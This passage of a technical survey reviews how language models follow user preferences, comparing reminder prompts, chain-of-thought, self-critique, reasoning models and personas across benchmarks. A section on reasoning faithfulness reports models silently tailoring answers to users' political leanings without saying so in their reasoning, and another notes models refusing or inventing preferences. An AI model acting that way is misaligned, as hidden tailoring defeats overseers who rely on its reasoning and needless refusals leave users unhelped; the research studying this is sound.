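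Summaries did worst when a user had asked the assistant to forget a preference. On these questions, both models scored 33 points lower with the summary than with the full history, because a summary can keep the preference and lose the request to forget it. For example, a user who has come to like jazz and asked the assistant to forget their old dislike could still get a plan for New Orleans that leaves jazz out. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 30 such questions.

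## Reminder prompts

Zhao and colleagues put their one-sentence reminder right after the question and wrote it in the user's voice. In it, the user asks the model to "take into account our earlier discussion" and to "provide an answer that is consistent with my preference." In the running example, the user asks for travel tips for New Orleans and adds this sentence without mentioning jazz.

This sentence indicates that the user has a relevant preference, revealed earlier in the conversation. It comes at the very end of the prompt, as close to the answer as possible. But it doesn't state the preference, its topic or its position in the conversation. The model still has to find the remark about jazz among ten unrelated turns, connect it with New Orleans and leave the jazz clubs out of the plan.

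In *MMPB* (2025), a test of personalization in models that handle images as well as text, long conversations on general topics lowered scores the most. When the conversation stayed on topics related to preferences, scores held up about as well as they did with a reminder. A reminder may therefore work partly by bringing the subject of preferences back into a conversation that has moved on.

Few users would type such a reminder themselves. An application could add it to every message, but it would also appear with questions that no preference applies to. It can also make answers worse when several preferences are in memory.

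### Results after ten turns

The table compares plain prompting with the reminder for explicit preferences, averaged over PrefEval's 20 topics.

| Model | Plain prompting | Reminder | Weakest topic with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 13.4% | 99.0% | Cars, 95.6% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 15.2% | 93.4% | Restaurants, 83.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 15.8% | 91.7% | Diet, 59.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.4% | 89.6% | Diet, 57.9% |
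| Llama 3 8B | 9.7% | 84.5% | Diet, 36.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.5% | 45.7% | Work style, 22.2% |

With the reminder, Claude 3 Sonnet failed on about ten of the 1,000 questions. Even Llama 3 8B, which scored lowest with plain prompting, got more than four in five right.

Some models did worse on certain topics than their averages suggest. Three did worst on diet and scored only 57% to 75% on restaurants. These topics include allergies and intolerances, where a wrong suggestion can cause harm. A general reminder to one of these smaller models is not reliable enough for a user with a peanut allergy.

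The four stronger models answered only the restaurant questions. With the reminder, GPT-4o and o1-preview both reached 98%, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 91%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached only 45%. Because GPT-4o matched o1-preview with the reminder, o1-preview's large lead under plain prompting at this short gap seems to have come from considering the user's preferences without being asked.

### Two models that gained much less

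With the reminder, Llama 3 70B scored almost 40 points lower than the smaller Llama 3 8B. Low scores on one or two topics can't explain the gap, because the 70B model was ahead only on diet and exceeded 70% only on learning resources.

Other methods show that Llama 3 70B could find and use the preferences. It scored 87.0% with self-critique and 84.6% with retrieval, but only 49.2% with chain-of-thought examples, about the same as with the reminder.

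The two methods that failed both require the model to search the whole conversation and produce a finished answer in one step. Self-critique gives it a draft to compare with the user's remarks, and retrieval does most of the searching for it. Perhaps Llama 3 70B performs poorly when it has to search and answer at the same time. That would not explain why the smaller model did so much better with the reminder. Zhao and colleagues give no cause, and their discussion of errors compares mainly the Claude and Mistral models.

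Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result is just as odd, because the older Claude 3 Sonnet scored 96% on the same restaurant topic with the same reminder. The difference is far too large to be chance. Refusals are a plausible cause, since Zhao and colleagues note that Claude models often refuse to answer when they can't recall a preference. Their breakdown of errors can't confirm this because it covers only the six models in the table.

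A developer therefore can't assume that a reminder will work on a new model just because it worked on a smaller or older one from the same company. A few dozen test questions are enough to detect a failure as large as these two.

### Invented preferences and refusals

A reminder makes models much less likely to ignore the user's preferences, but it also leads to errors that are rare with plain prompting. The words "my preference" imply that a preference exists. If the model can't find one, it has to make one up, contradict the user or ignore the instruction.

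In the New Orleans case, a model that has lost track of the remark about jazz might write, "Since you enjoy live music, I've planned two evenings on Frenchmen Street." The street is known for its jazz clubs, so the plan violates the user's real preference to satisfy one the model made up. Zhao and colleagues found that all the prompting methods they tried encouraged models to invent preferences in this way.

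PrefEval probably understates how often models invent preferences, because it counts an invented preference as an error only if the reply also violates the real one. Suppose a user who wants to avoid jazz and has no children asks for a travel plan, and the model writes, "Since you're traveling with a toddler, here are some museums and parks." The reply passes because it contains no jazz and gives useful suggestions.

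Models can invent user preferences even when their context contains none. In *Leto*, Chen and Paracha (2026) used PrefEval to compare memory systems built around GPT-4o-mini. Without access to the earlier conversation, the model attributed a false preference to the user and violated the real one in 24% of its answers. With the full conversation in its context, it did so in 31%.

The other new error is a refusal. In the running example, the model might reply, "I'm sorry, but we haven't talked about your travel preferences. Could you tell me what you like?" The user did mention jazz, so this reply is wrong as well as unhelpful.

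Zhao and colleagues report that refusals made up a large part of Claude 3 Sonnet's errors with prompting methods. With the reminder, though, the model made errors in only 1% of its answers after ten turns. Both refusals and invented preferences become more common in longer conversations, where models lose track of more remarks.

For the user, a refusal is often better than an invented preference. After a refusal, the user can repeat in one message that they don't like jazz. An invented preference can go unnoticed, especially when it sounds plausible, and an application with memory might save it. If the forgotten remark was about an allergy, asking the user is far safer than making a confident guess. PrefEval's accuracy score counts a refusal and an invented preference equally, as one failure each.

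### Wording, position and repetition

A different wording could allow for the possibility that no stated preference is relevant: "If I've mentioned a preference that matters here, please take it into account." Zhao and colleagues' retrieval prompt includes a similar caveat, that "there may be no context that is useful" among the exchanges it supplies. They found that retrieval led to fewer invented preferences, particularly for Mistral 8x7B. The caveat may have contributed, but the main reason is probably the retrieved text itself.

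*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* uses a reminder that tells the model to decide "whether and how to use preferences". It offers three strategies: ignore the preferences, let them support the task, or let them dominate the answer. Unlike PrefEval's reminder, this one allows the model to leave a preference out, which should matter most when the preference is irrelevant to the question.

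*Towards Natural Personalization* places its reminder before the question instead of after it. The instruction to "recall my preference indicated in the conversation history" comes before the user says they want to visit New Orleans. This reminder also helped, though the tests used implied preferences and much longer conversations. Each benchmark tried only one wording in one position, so comparing their scores can't show which arrangement is better. Since the question is short, the reminder is close to the answer in both cases.

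More detailed evidence on wording and repetition comes from a related problem, in which a model has to keep up a role assigned at the start. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who talks to a friend about school. Without any intervention, the symptoms gradually faded from the student's messages over 28 turns, and judge models' average rating of them fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a scale from 0 to 54.

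The researchers tried three kinds of added message. A general reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt, without repeating its content, slowed the decline by 22% to 27%. Repeating the whole persona description slowed it by 35% to 38%. The most effective message, which slowed it by 87%, came from a separate model that monitored the conversation and wrote two to four sentences about the particular behavior that was missing or exaggerated.

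The general reminder is the closest to PrefEval's because it also refers to earlier text without repeating it. It had a clear effect on students with severe symptoms but no significant effect on those with moderate ones. Leins and colleagues suggest that a general reminder may be enough for a striking persona but too vague for a subtle one. Similarly, a model could easily recall a severe allergy after a general reminder but may need a more specific cue to recall a mild dislike of crowded restaurants.

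The effect also seems to wear off quickly. Each reminder stayed in the model's context for only one reply. The score fell by about half a point on average between ratings separated by a general reminder, and by almost five points between ratings without one, although the second figure includes the steep decline at the start of the conversation. In separate runs, giving five reminders instead of three slowed the overall decline only slightly. Reminding the model when it had visibly drifted worked no better on average than reminding it on a fixed schedule.

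*Drift No More?* (2025) similarly found that reminding models of their goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced drift in multi-turn tasks. A model needs its goal or role in every reply, but a preference such as a dislike of jazz may matter only once in a hundred turns. For preferences, it makes more sense to attach a reminder to the relevant question than to repeat it throughout the conversation.

### Naming the preference

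A reminder can also state the preference, as in "Please remember that I don't like jazz." The model then only needs to apply the preference, without finding or interpreting the user's earlier remark.

*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested each of 1,000 preferences in two ways, first with a direct question such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" and then with a task in which the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic. The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could state when asked. Reminders are meant to fix this kind of failure, which occurs even in a fairly recent model.

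The researchers then looked at cases where GPT-4o-mini, working with the memory system Mem0, had stated the preference correctly but not acted on it. In 273 of these cases, the user had originally stated the preference outright. Repeating the task in these cases with the original conversation excerpt in the prompt fixed 49% of them. Stating the preference itself, as in "This user has a pollen allergy", fixed another 35%. The remaining 16% failed both times.

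These figures may be a little generous, because a reply passed if it took the preference into account better than the same model's reply without any memory, which is a looser standard than PrefEval's. The difference between the two prompts is still informative, since even for a plainly stated preference, about a third of the failures disappeared only when the preference appeared without the surrounding conversation.

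Chen and Paracha obtained a similar result on PrefEval itself. Their system, Leto, writes a short profile of the user in advance and puts it in every prompt. After ten unrelated turns, GPT-4o-mini scored 60.5% with Leto and 3.3% with the full conversation. The researchers counted a preference as present if at least 40% of its words matched. By that measure, the preference reached the model in 84% of cases, and the model followed it in 64% of those. A weak model may therefore not follow a preference even when the prompt names it.

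An application can name the relevant preference in a reminder only if it has already selected the right one. This is trivial for a user with a single remark about jazz, but someone with 200 saved memories may have five that could affect a trip to New Orleans. A general reminder leaves this choice to the model. That makes it less precise, but a preference can still influence the answer even if the memory system failed to save it.

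### What a reminder costs

*Towards Natural Personalization* measured how many tokens each method used with a conversation history of about 142,000 tokens.

| Method | Extra input tokens | Output tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Output tokens, GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0 | 638 | 935 |
| Reminder | 35 | 931 | 939 |
| Retrieval | 1,232 | 877 | 1,016 |
| Chain-of-thought with examples | 2,119 | 1,193 | 1,107 |

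The researchers call the reminder the most cost-efficient of these methods. It adds only 35 input tokens, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced 46% more output with it than without it, while the length of GPT-5 mini's output hardly changed. Providers usually charge more for output than for input, so with some models the longer output will cost more than the reminder itself.

Even the 2,119 tokens of worked examples add only about 1.4% to the input when the history is this long, but they would add about 70% to a conversation of 3,000 tokens.

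Each method in the table needs one call to the model, although retrieval also requires a similarity search beforehand. Zhao and colleagues' version of self-critique takes three calls, one each for the first answer, the critique and the revision. The model processes the conversation in every call, so the input is roughly three times as large unless the provider stores and reuses the conversation between calls. Self-critique did not improve on the reminder for Claude 3 Haiku (91.1% against 91.7%), but it nearly doubled the score for Llama 3 70B.

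## Chain-of-thought, self-critique and reasoning models

A model can also work out what the user wants by writing extra text before its final answer. Researchers call several such methods "reasoning", and each helps the model in a different way.

A chain-of-thought prompt either includes worked examples, in which an assistant reasons from a preference to a good answer, or just instructs the model to think step by step. In self-critique, the model answers first, then criticizes and rewrites its answer. A reasoning model, such as o1-preview or DeepSeek-R1, has learned during training to think at length before answering, so it needs no special prompt to do so.

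In the New Orleans case, worked examples might show the model how an assistant planned a summer for someone who is afraid of insects. With a step-by-step instruction, the model's steps might never mention jazz. With self-critique, the model would have a draft full of jazz clubs to correct. A reasoning model might bring up the remark about jazz without being prompted, or its reasoning might cover only hotels and the weather.

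PrefEval tested worked examples and self-critique, but not an instruction to think step by step on its own. Its chain-of-thought scores therefore don't show whether thinking in steps helps a model follow preferences.

### What the chain-of-thought prompt contains

Zhao and colleagues' prompt begins with the statement that "a good assistant should carefully consider the user's stated preferences". Five examples follow, each with a different user, including one who has a phobia of insects and wants outdoor activities, a vegan looking for dinner recipes, and someone sensitive to caffeine who needs energy in the mornings.

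Each sample answer states the preference, explains what follows from it, and then makes suggestions. The answer about insects, for example, rules out camping and picnics before it suggests beaches and outdoor malls. The "chain of thought" is only a few sentences long and is part of the reply to the user.

After the examples, the prompt ends with an instruction to answer the next question "while considering my preferences". The instruction specifies that these are the preferences from the earlier conversation, "not the user preferences in the examples above". This instruction is a reminder, so the full prompt consists of a reminder plus five examples.

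The table shows the results for explicit preferences after ten unrelated turns, averaged over PrefEval's 20 topics.

| Model | Reminder alone | Chain-of-thought with examples | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.0% | 79.2% | 93.3% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 93.4% | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.7% | 77.1% | 91.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 89.6% | 56.2% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84.5% | 46.3% | 74.0% |
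| Llama 3 70B | 45.7% | 49.2% | 87.0% |

These models scored between 10% and 17% with plain prompting and far higher with chain-of-thought. But five of the six scored 7 to 38 points lower with chain-of-thought than with the reminder alone. The sixth, Llama 3 70B, scored slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Why the examples may do harm

The examples are the most likely cause of the lower scores, since the prompt already contains a reminder. This is an inference, because Zhao and colleagues did not test the same prompt without the examples. The two reminders also differ in wording, and the chain-of-thought version comes before the question instead of after it.

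The examples could do harm in several ways. They put five strangers' preferences right next to the question, while the user's own preference is ten turns back. The prompt's warning not to use them suggests that the researchers saw this risk. The examples also show how to apply a preference that is already at hand, but not how to find one in a long conversation. And because every sample answer opens by naming a preference, a model that copies the format has to name one too, even if it has failed to find the user's.

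Claude 3 Sonnet's scores fit the first explanation. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it scored only 32% on diet and 41% on restaurants, but above 70% on most other topics. With the reminder, it scored 98% on diet and 96% on restaurants. At least two of the five examples involve food or drink, so the model may have confused the vegan or the caffeine-sensitive user with the real one.

Llama 3 8B shows a different pattern, scoring 37% on diet with either prompt but falling on games from 98% with the reminder to 22% with chain-of-thought. A small model may have trouble finding the user's remark when the prompt contains so much other text about preferences. Confusion about food can't explain the drop, since it happened on games.

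Tests on other tasks partly support the idea that examples can hurt. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, added four worked examples to a step-by-step prompt for simple writing instructions. The scores of all four Llama models and Mistral 8x7B fell by more than 20 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose by 8. On more complicated instructions, examples hurt some models and helped others, including Llama 3.1 70B, which gained almost 7 points. These results match PrefEval's only loosely, since Mistral 8x7B lost less on PrefEval than any other model whose score fell.

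*MMPB* compared plain prompting, a step-by-step instruction, a reminder, and examples with and without reasoning. On a task called awareness, the reminder scored highest, while the step-by-step instruction and both kinds of examples scored below plain prompting. The overall differences between the five methods were not statistically significant.

A developer who wants to use worked examples should therefore compare them with a reminder alone. Examples in which the assistant must first find the relevant remark in an earlier conversation may also help. *Towards Natural Personalization* uses three examples instead of five, but they too mainly show a good final answer.

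### Draft, critique, rewrite

In PrefEval's self-critique method, the model first answers with plain prompting. A second message tells it to check whether its reply "adheres to or violates any user preferences stated earlier" and write a two-sentence critique. A third message asks for a new version that follows those preferences more closely.

In the running example, the draft would probably send the user to Frenchmen Street and Preservation Hall. The critique might read: "The user said they don't like jazz. I should replace the two jazz venues in my plan." The rewrite could then offer a cooking class and a river cruise without a band.

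Self-critique also includes a reminder, since both added messages mention preferences, but it gives the model a draft to check as well. Most of the drafts were bad, but the later steps corrected most of them. Claude 3 Sonnet's score rose from 13% to 93%.

Self-critique takes two more calls than the reminder, but on average it did much better only with Llama 3 70B. It did about as well as the reminder with Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral 7B, and between 6 and 13 points worse with the other three models.

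Diet may be an exception for some models. Llama 3 8B scored 63% on diet with self-critique and 37% with the reminder, even though its average was lower with self-critique. Llama 3 70B also did much better on diet with self-critique, but Claude 3 Sonnet and Mistral 8x7B did better with the reminder. Perhaps a weaker model is better at detecting peanuts in a finished list of dishes than at avoiding them while writing the list for someone with an allergy.

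### A critic that cannot find the preference

On multiple-choice questions, self-critique sometimes did worse than plain prompting. Zhao and colleagues read the critiques and revisions to see why. When a model could not find the user's preference, it tended to make one up and then switch from its first choice to another option at random.

Suppose the model first picks the swamp tour, the only option without jazz. It then looks for the user's preferences, finds none, and writes that the user "would probably enjoy live music". In its rewrite, it replaces the swamp tour, which was correct, with a jazz brunch.

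Suppose a model answers questions with four options and always switches from its first answer to another option at random. The new answer can be correct only if the first was wrong, and then it is correct one time in three. If *p* is the share of first answers that are correct, the model's accuracy after switching is (1 − *p*)/3. A model that starts at 50% would fall to about 17%. Switching this way lowers the accuracy of any model that starts above 25%, the level expected from guessing.

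A poor rewrite does less harm to written answers because the first draft is usually wrong anyway. The request for a rewrite also encourages needless changes, because it applies whatever the critique found and implies that the answer should move closer to the user's preferences.

Li and colleagues tested a version of self-critique in which the model may keep its first answer if it rates that answer as satisfactory. Compared with step-by-step prompting alone, this raised the scores of 11 of 14 models on simple instructions but lowered the scores of 10 on complicated ones. The smallest models also did worse on simple instructions, probably because they evaluate their own answers poorly. In these tests, the instructions were in the same prompt as the task, so the model did not have to search for them during the critique, as it would in a long conversation.

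A safer self-critique prompt would ask the model to quote the user's remark that states or implies a preference before criticizing its draft, and to keep the draft if it finds no such remark. PrefEval did not test this variation.

### How thinking can hurt instruction following

Self-critique adds reasoning after the first answer. Reasoning before the answer clearly helps with mathematics and programming, but Li and colleagues found that it often makes models worse at following instructions.

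In a test of 14 models, telling them to reason step by step lowered the scores of 13 on IFEval and all 14 on ComplexBench. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0% on IFEval. IFEval has 541 prompts with simple requirements that a program can check, such as "write at least 400 words". ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions that combine several requirements, some of which depend on others.

Stronger models lost much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval without the instruction and 90.2% with it. It also scored 90.2% with its built-in thinking turned on. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 83.3%, about two points below DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. The two DeepSeek models also differ in training, so thinking may not be the only cause.

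The researchers then read more than 1,500 cases. Reasoning helped with structure, such as valid formatting, and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on content and missed a simple rule, or when it added something meant to help that broke a rule, such as a translation in an answer that had to be entirely in a foreign language.

Either failure could lead a model to violate a user's preference. If a user who wants to avoid jazz asks for a three-day plan for New Orleans, the model might carefully account for opening hours and distances but forget the preference. Or it might plan a trip without jazz and then recommend an evening at Preservation Hall, a jazz venue.

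### Attention to the user's remark

Li and colleagues suspected that thinking draws the model away from the instructions. In a language model, a mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Attention has many parallel parts, called heads, and each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens.

The researchers measured the model's average attention weight on the words that state a requirement while it wrote its answer, both with and without step-by-step reasoning. In most cases the weight was lower after reasoning, and in a small Qwen model the drop was larger when reasoning had led to a worse answer.

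*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) offers a simple explanation. An attention head's total weight is fixed, so every token of reasoning competes with the original input. If a remark about jazz has 5% of a head's attention and the new reasoning takes up 60%, the remark is left with 2%, other things being equal.

Diluted attention can't be the whole explanation. Longer reasoning should dilute attention more, but Li and colleagues found no meaningful link between the length of the reasoning and how well models followed instructions. Reasoning can also restate the user's preference. If the model writes "the user dislikes jazz" while thinking, that copy is close to the answer, and attention to the original remark matters less.

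*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) suggests that when a model has to solve a problem and obey extra requirements at the same time, too much attention to the requirements can interfere with solving the problem. In 50 failures that its researchers read, models that answered directly were more prone to reasoning errors, while models that used chain-of-thought often got the required form of the output wrong.

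### The same model with thinking on and off

The effect of thinking is hard to isolate when comparing different models or different prompts. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) kept each model and prompt the same and switched the model's thinking mode on and off.

On IFEval, thinking lowered the scores of five Qwen3 models by only 0.6 to 3.5 points. Three of Tencent's four Hunyuan models improved slightly, and the fourth did not change. But many individual answers got better or worse, and these changes largely cancelled out. For Qwen3-14B, thinking fixed 4.8% of the answers and spoiled 5.4%.

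Senthil Kumar sorted the requirements by how thinking affected them. Thinking helped with what he calls planning, which includes reaching a required word count or coordinating several parts of an answer. It hurt precision, where a single slip breaks the rule, as with "no commas" or "all lowercase". In the Qwen3 models, planning improved by 5.3 points and precision fell by 8.5. He defined the groups from the Qwen3 results, but the same pattern then appeared in all four Hunyuan models.

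Much of the loss in precision came from changes in answer length, since longer answers have more places for a stray comma. Among answers of similar length, precision fell by about 2 points instead of 8.5.

A dislike of jazz resembles both groups in part. Thinking should help the model plan a trip around it and recognize that a "traditional New Orleans music brunch" probably means jazz. But a single jazz club in a long itinerary breaks the preference, just as a single comma breaks a ban on commas. Thinking may therefore help more with choosing the theme of the trip than with keeping every line consistent. Style preferences, such as "never use bullet points", seem closer to precision tasks, so thinking may do more to make the model break them. Neither study tested this on preferences that a user had mentioned earlier.

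Senthil Kumar also checked whether the thinking addressed the relevant rule. For planning requirements, how relevant the thinking was to the rule was almost unrelated to whether the answer obeyed it. Average relevance was highest in the 39 cases where thinking had turned a success into a failure. A model can evidently consider a rule and still break it, as in PrefEval's "inconsistent" replies.

*Think-While-Generating* (2025) suggests a possible reason for long personalized texts. A model that thinks only once, at the start, has to work out everything the answer will need. The paper's method instead has the model reason as it writes, so that each bit of reasoning guides a small part of the text. In a ten-day travel plan, the model could then consider the user's dislike of jazz again when it reaches the last evening.

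### Do reasoning models follow preferences better?

The evidence on reasoning models is mixed. In PrefEval, o1-preview did far better than the other models with plain prompting after ten turns. *PersonaMem-v2* also found that reasoning models did best when users only hinted at their preferences.

Other tests found no such advantage. In *PersonaFeedback* (2025), the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini scored about the same as the chat models GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5-preview. A version of Qwen2.5-32B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did worse than the ordinary chat version. These models differ in more than reasoning, but *MIRROR* (2026) compared thinking modes directly by having models write personalized abstracts, product reviews and texts on given topics. Turning on thinking brought no consistent gain.

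These results are compatible if thinking mainly helps a model notice or work out a preference. Once the preference is clear, more thinking may do little to help the model write a suitable text. This would also explain why a reminder erased o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o.

Personalization can also make the task itself harder. In *PrefDisco* (2025), models had to ask questions to learn a user's preferences and then adapt their reasoning. In 29% of cases, the personalized answer was worse than a generic one, and results on mathematical problems were consistently worse. The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, although they had five turns to ask them.

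Reasoning could lead a model to overuse a preference. Lu and colleagues describe an answer about coffee in which the model suggested another shop or a later purchase instead of choosing something within the user's budget. They suspect that once a model has decided to satisfy a preference, further reasoning helps it find ways to do so despite the situation. They propose having the model first decide whether the preference applies, but have not tested this.

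It is becoming hard to compare today's leading models with and without reasoning, because they may reason even when not prompted to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to stop the model from writing out its reasoning without the chain-of-thought prompt. The most accurate of the 36 models they tested gained 16.0 points from chain-of-thought over answers it was forced to give directly, but only 2.7 points over answers it was merely asked to give directly.

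Users can no longer turn off reasoning in flagship models, according to Ariel and colleagues. Telling these models to "think step by step" probably adds little, because they already do so. Reminding them of the user's preferences can still help, because it gives them something specific to reason about.

### Does the reasoning show which preference mattered?

If a model leaves jazz out of a trip plan, its written reasoning might show whether it used the user's earlier remark about jazz or left it out by chance. A developer could also use the reasoning to check whether a saved memory influenced an answer. This works only if the model writes down its decision to use the preference.

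Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, built a test called FACE-Eval. They gave 15 open-weight reasoning models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each of 5,000 prompts also contained information about the user's leanings, such as whether they were liberal or conservative, or skeptical or trusting of authority. Another 100 prompts had no such information and served as controls.

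The researchers put the information either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a lookup of emails or notes. They presented it either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as browsing history, from which the model had to infer the leaning. One judge model read only the reasoning and checked whether it stated a decision to tailor the answer, and another read only the answer and checked whether it took the user's side. To exclude opinions the model would have given anyway, the researchers counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without the information.

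Their main measure is the share of all answers that follow the user's leaning without saying so in the reasoning. They call this unverbalized adoption and calculate it as

unverbalized adoption = *F* × (1 − *V*),

where *F* is the share of answers that follow the leaning and *V* is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision. If half of the answers follow the leaning and 60% of those say so, unverbalized adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

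Depending on the condition, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the user's leaning. All 15 models stated the decision more often when the information was explicit than when they had to infer it, and more often when it came from the user's message than from a tool. Models followed the leaning without saying so 3 to 21 percentage points more often when the information came from a tool.

Models stated the decision more often after a summary than after raw material, but only partly because raw material is harder to understand. In a separate task, the 11 models tested usually identified the user's leaning correctly from either form. The difference remained even when the models rated both forms as about equally clear.

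For preference following, this means the reasoning is least informative where users would most like an explanation. If someone says "I don't like jazz" and asks for travel tips, the reasoning will probably mention the dislike. If an assistant infers the dislike from old emails, it may leave out jazz without showing that decision in its reasoning. The comparison has limits, though, since tailoring an answer on refugees to the user's politics is questionable in a way that leaving out jazz is not, and models may discuss the two differently.

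Prompts did not reliably solve the problem. Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of each relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. In seven models, this narrowed the difference between how open they were about information in user messages and in tool results, but in four it widened the difference. In the Qwen models, the difference narrowed mostly because they became less open about information in the user's message. More thinking helped OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models but made no clear difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

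The exact rates depend on the judge. A second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, found stated decisions more often in every model, though the main differences remained. When used to detect tailored answers from the whole transcript, the same model ranked a tailored case above an untailored one about 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading the reasoning as well as the answer improved this by at most two percentage points.

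Even a clearly stated decision doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested how much 16 models' answers depended on individual steps of their written reasoning. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary for judging reviews and solving math problems. For o4-mini, the figure was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. A more direct way to test a preference's influence is to remove the remark about jazz from the conversation, ask again several times, and check whether the answers still include jazz clubs.

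## Persona-based reasoning

Persona-based reasoning directs the model to reason about the user, which a step-by-step prompt does not require. The model works from a written description of the user, called a persona or profile, and fits its answer to that description. It can infer the persona from the user's earlier messages or receive one written by the user, the application or another model. ChatGPT's memory summary, for example, gives the model a ready-made persona.

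In persona-based reasoning, the persona describes the user, and the model remains an assistant. In many dialogue systems, "persona" instead means a character that the model plays, like the student with ADHD in Leins and colleagues' experiments. A careless prompt writer can confuse the two by writing "You dislike jazz," which describes the model, instead of "The user dislikes jazz," which describes the person planning the trip.

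PrefEval also uses the term "persona-driven," but only for dialogues in which the user reveals a preference in passing. The model receives no description of the user, and researchers can try any kind of prompt on these dialogues.

### From scattered remarks to a plan

Suppose the user never says outright that they dislike jazz. Earlier in the conversation, they chose a comedy show over a jazz quartet, mentioned that the family left a restaurant with a jazz trio before dessert, and asked for a café where friends could hear each other. Now they ask for travel tips for New Orleans. Persona-based reasoning takes four steps:

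1. The model collects the remarks that reveal something about the user's tastes.
2. It writes a persona from them: "The user avoids live jazz and prefers places where people can talk."
3. It works out what the persona implies for this query. Jazz clubs and jazz brunches are out, a hotel on Bourbon Street would be too loud, and a restaurant with a quiet courtyard would be a good choice.
4. It writes the travel plan.

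One prompt can request all four steps, or an application can complete the first two in advance and store the persona, leaving the model only the last two for later questions. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) describes an agent that keeps refining a single user profile as it goes through a dialogue turn by turn.

A persona is useful mainly because it applies to more situations than a specific preference does. For example, a preference for places where people can talk is relevant to choosing a hotel, while a dislike of jazz rarely is. A good persona could even help with topics the user has never discussed, such as where to sit on a train.

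But a short description loses information. If the model shortens the persona to "dislikes live music", the user may miss a zydeco dance they would have loved. The persona may leave out an exception, such as a niece who plays the trumpet. It also omits its sources, so the model can't take into account that the preference for quiet places rests on one question about a café.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, analyzed conversations with ChatGPT and found that some people's needs varied by subject. For example, a user might want step-by-step reasoning in math but quick takeaways in everyday advice. A persona that just reads "prefers short answers" would be wrong for that user's math questions. Including the user's original remarks with the persona would let the model check the persona against them, but would lengthen the prompt.

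### Guessing the reason for a choice

Writing a persona means explaining why the user said or chose something, and several explanations may fit. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who asks what to eat tonight and prefers the answer "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak". This person may want a vegetarian option, or may like the answer's enthusiasm or brevity.

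The researchers tested how well models find such explanations. They used four datasets in which people had compared two responses to the same prompt. The datasets included advice questions, everyday dialogues and memory aids for vocabulary. Nine models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families each saw a prompt with both responses and five worked examples, then wrote a one-sentence persona of someone who would prefer a given response. To limit stereotyping, the researchers asked for broad traits and interests instead of attributes such as race.

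The models wrote personas for the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones. A response that most people reject can still suit someone, such as a user who wants a short answer when most users want detail.

To check a persona, GPT-4o used it to predict which response the person would prefer. With personas from Llama 3.1 405B, the best model, GPT-4o predicted the intended response 91% of the time. Its judgments matched those of three PhD students in 90% of cases.

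This accuracy shows that a persona can explain a choice, but not that it describes the person who made it. "The user is a vegetarian" would pass the test for the pizza example even if the user only wanted a short answer. If the user later asked for a restaurant in New Orleans, the vegetarian persona would lead to the wrong recommendations.

### What prompting alone achieves

A plausible persona is useful only if the model gives better answers with it. Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025), in *WikiPersonas*, tested this with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. They chose 50 famous people with contrasting views on topics such as diet and politics. Because these people are famous, GPT-4 could judge from public knowledge which answers they would prefer. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's choices 78% of the time.

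Zephyr wrote a two-paragraph persona describing a person's background and preferences, based on examples of answers the person would like but without the person's name. These personas were barely specific to the person. On a scale from 0 to 1, their word overlap with a reference description was 0.23 for the right person and 0.22 for a random other person. GPT-4's personas did slightly better, with 0.29 against 0.26. Word overlap is a crude measure, since two good descriptions can use different words, but a good persona should match the right person much better than a random one.

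The researchers then gave Zephyr the personas from GPT-4 and had it answer 100 questions, two for each person. GPT-4 preferred the answer written with the persona only 45% of the time. With so few questions, this could be chance, so it doesn't show that the persona did harm, but it suggests that a small model may gain little even from a persona that a stronger model wrote.

Jin and colleagues found a similarly small effect with real users. They took 100 people with at least ten ChatGPT conversations each and set aside each person's last five. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a persona from the older conversations and put it before the user's prompt. OpenAI's o3 read the same older conversations, inferred its own profile of the user, and compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original one.

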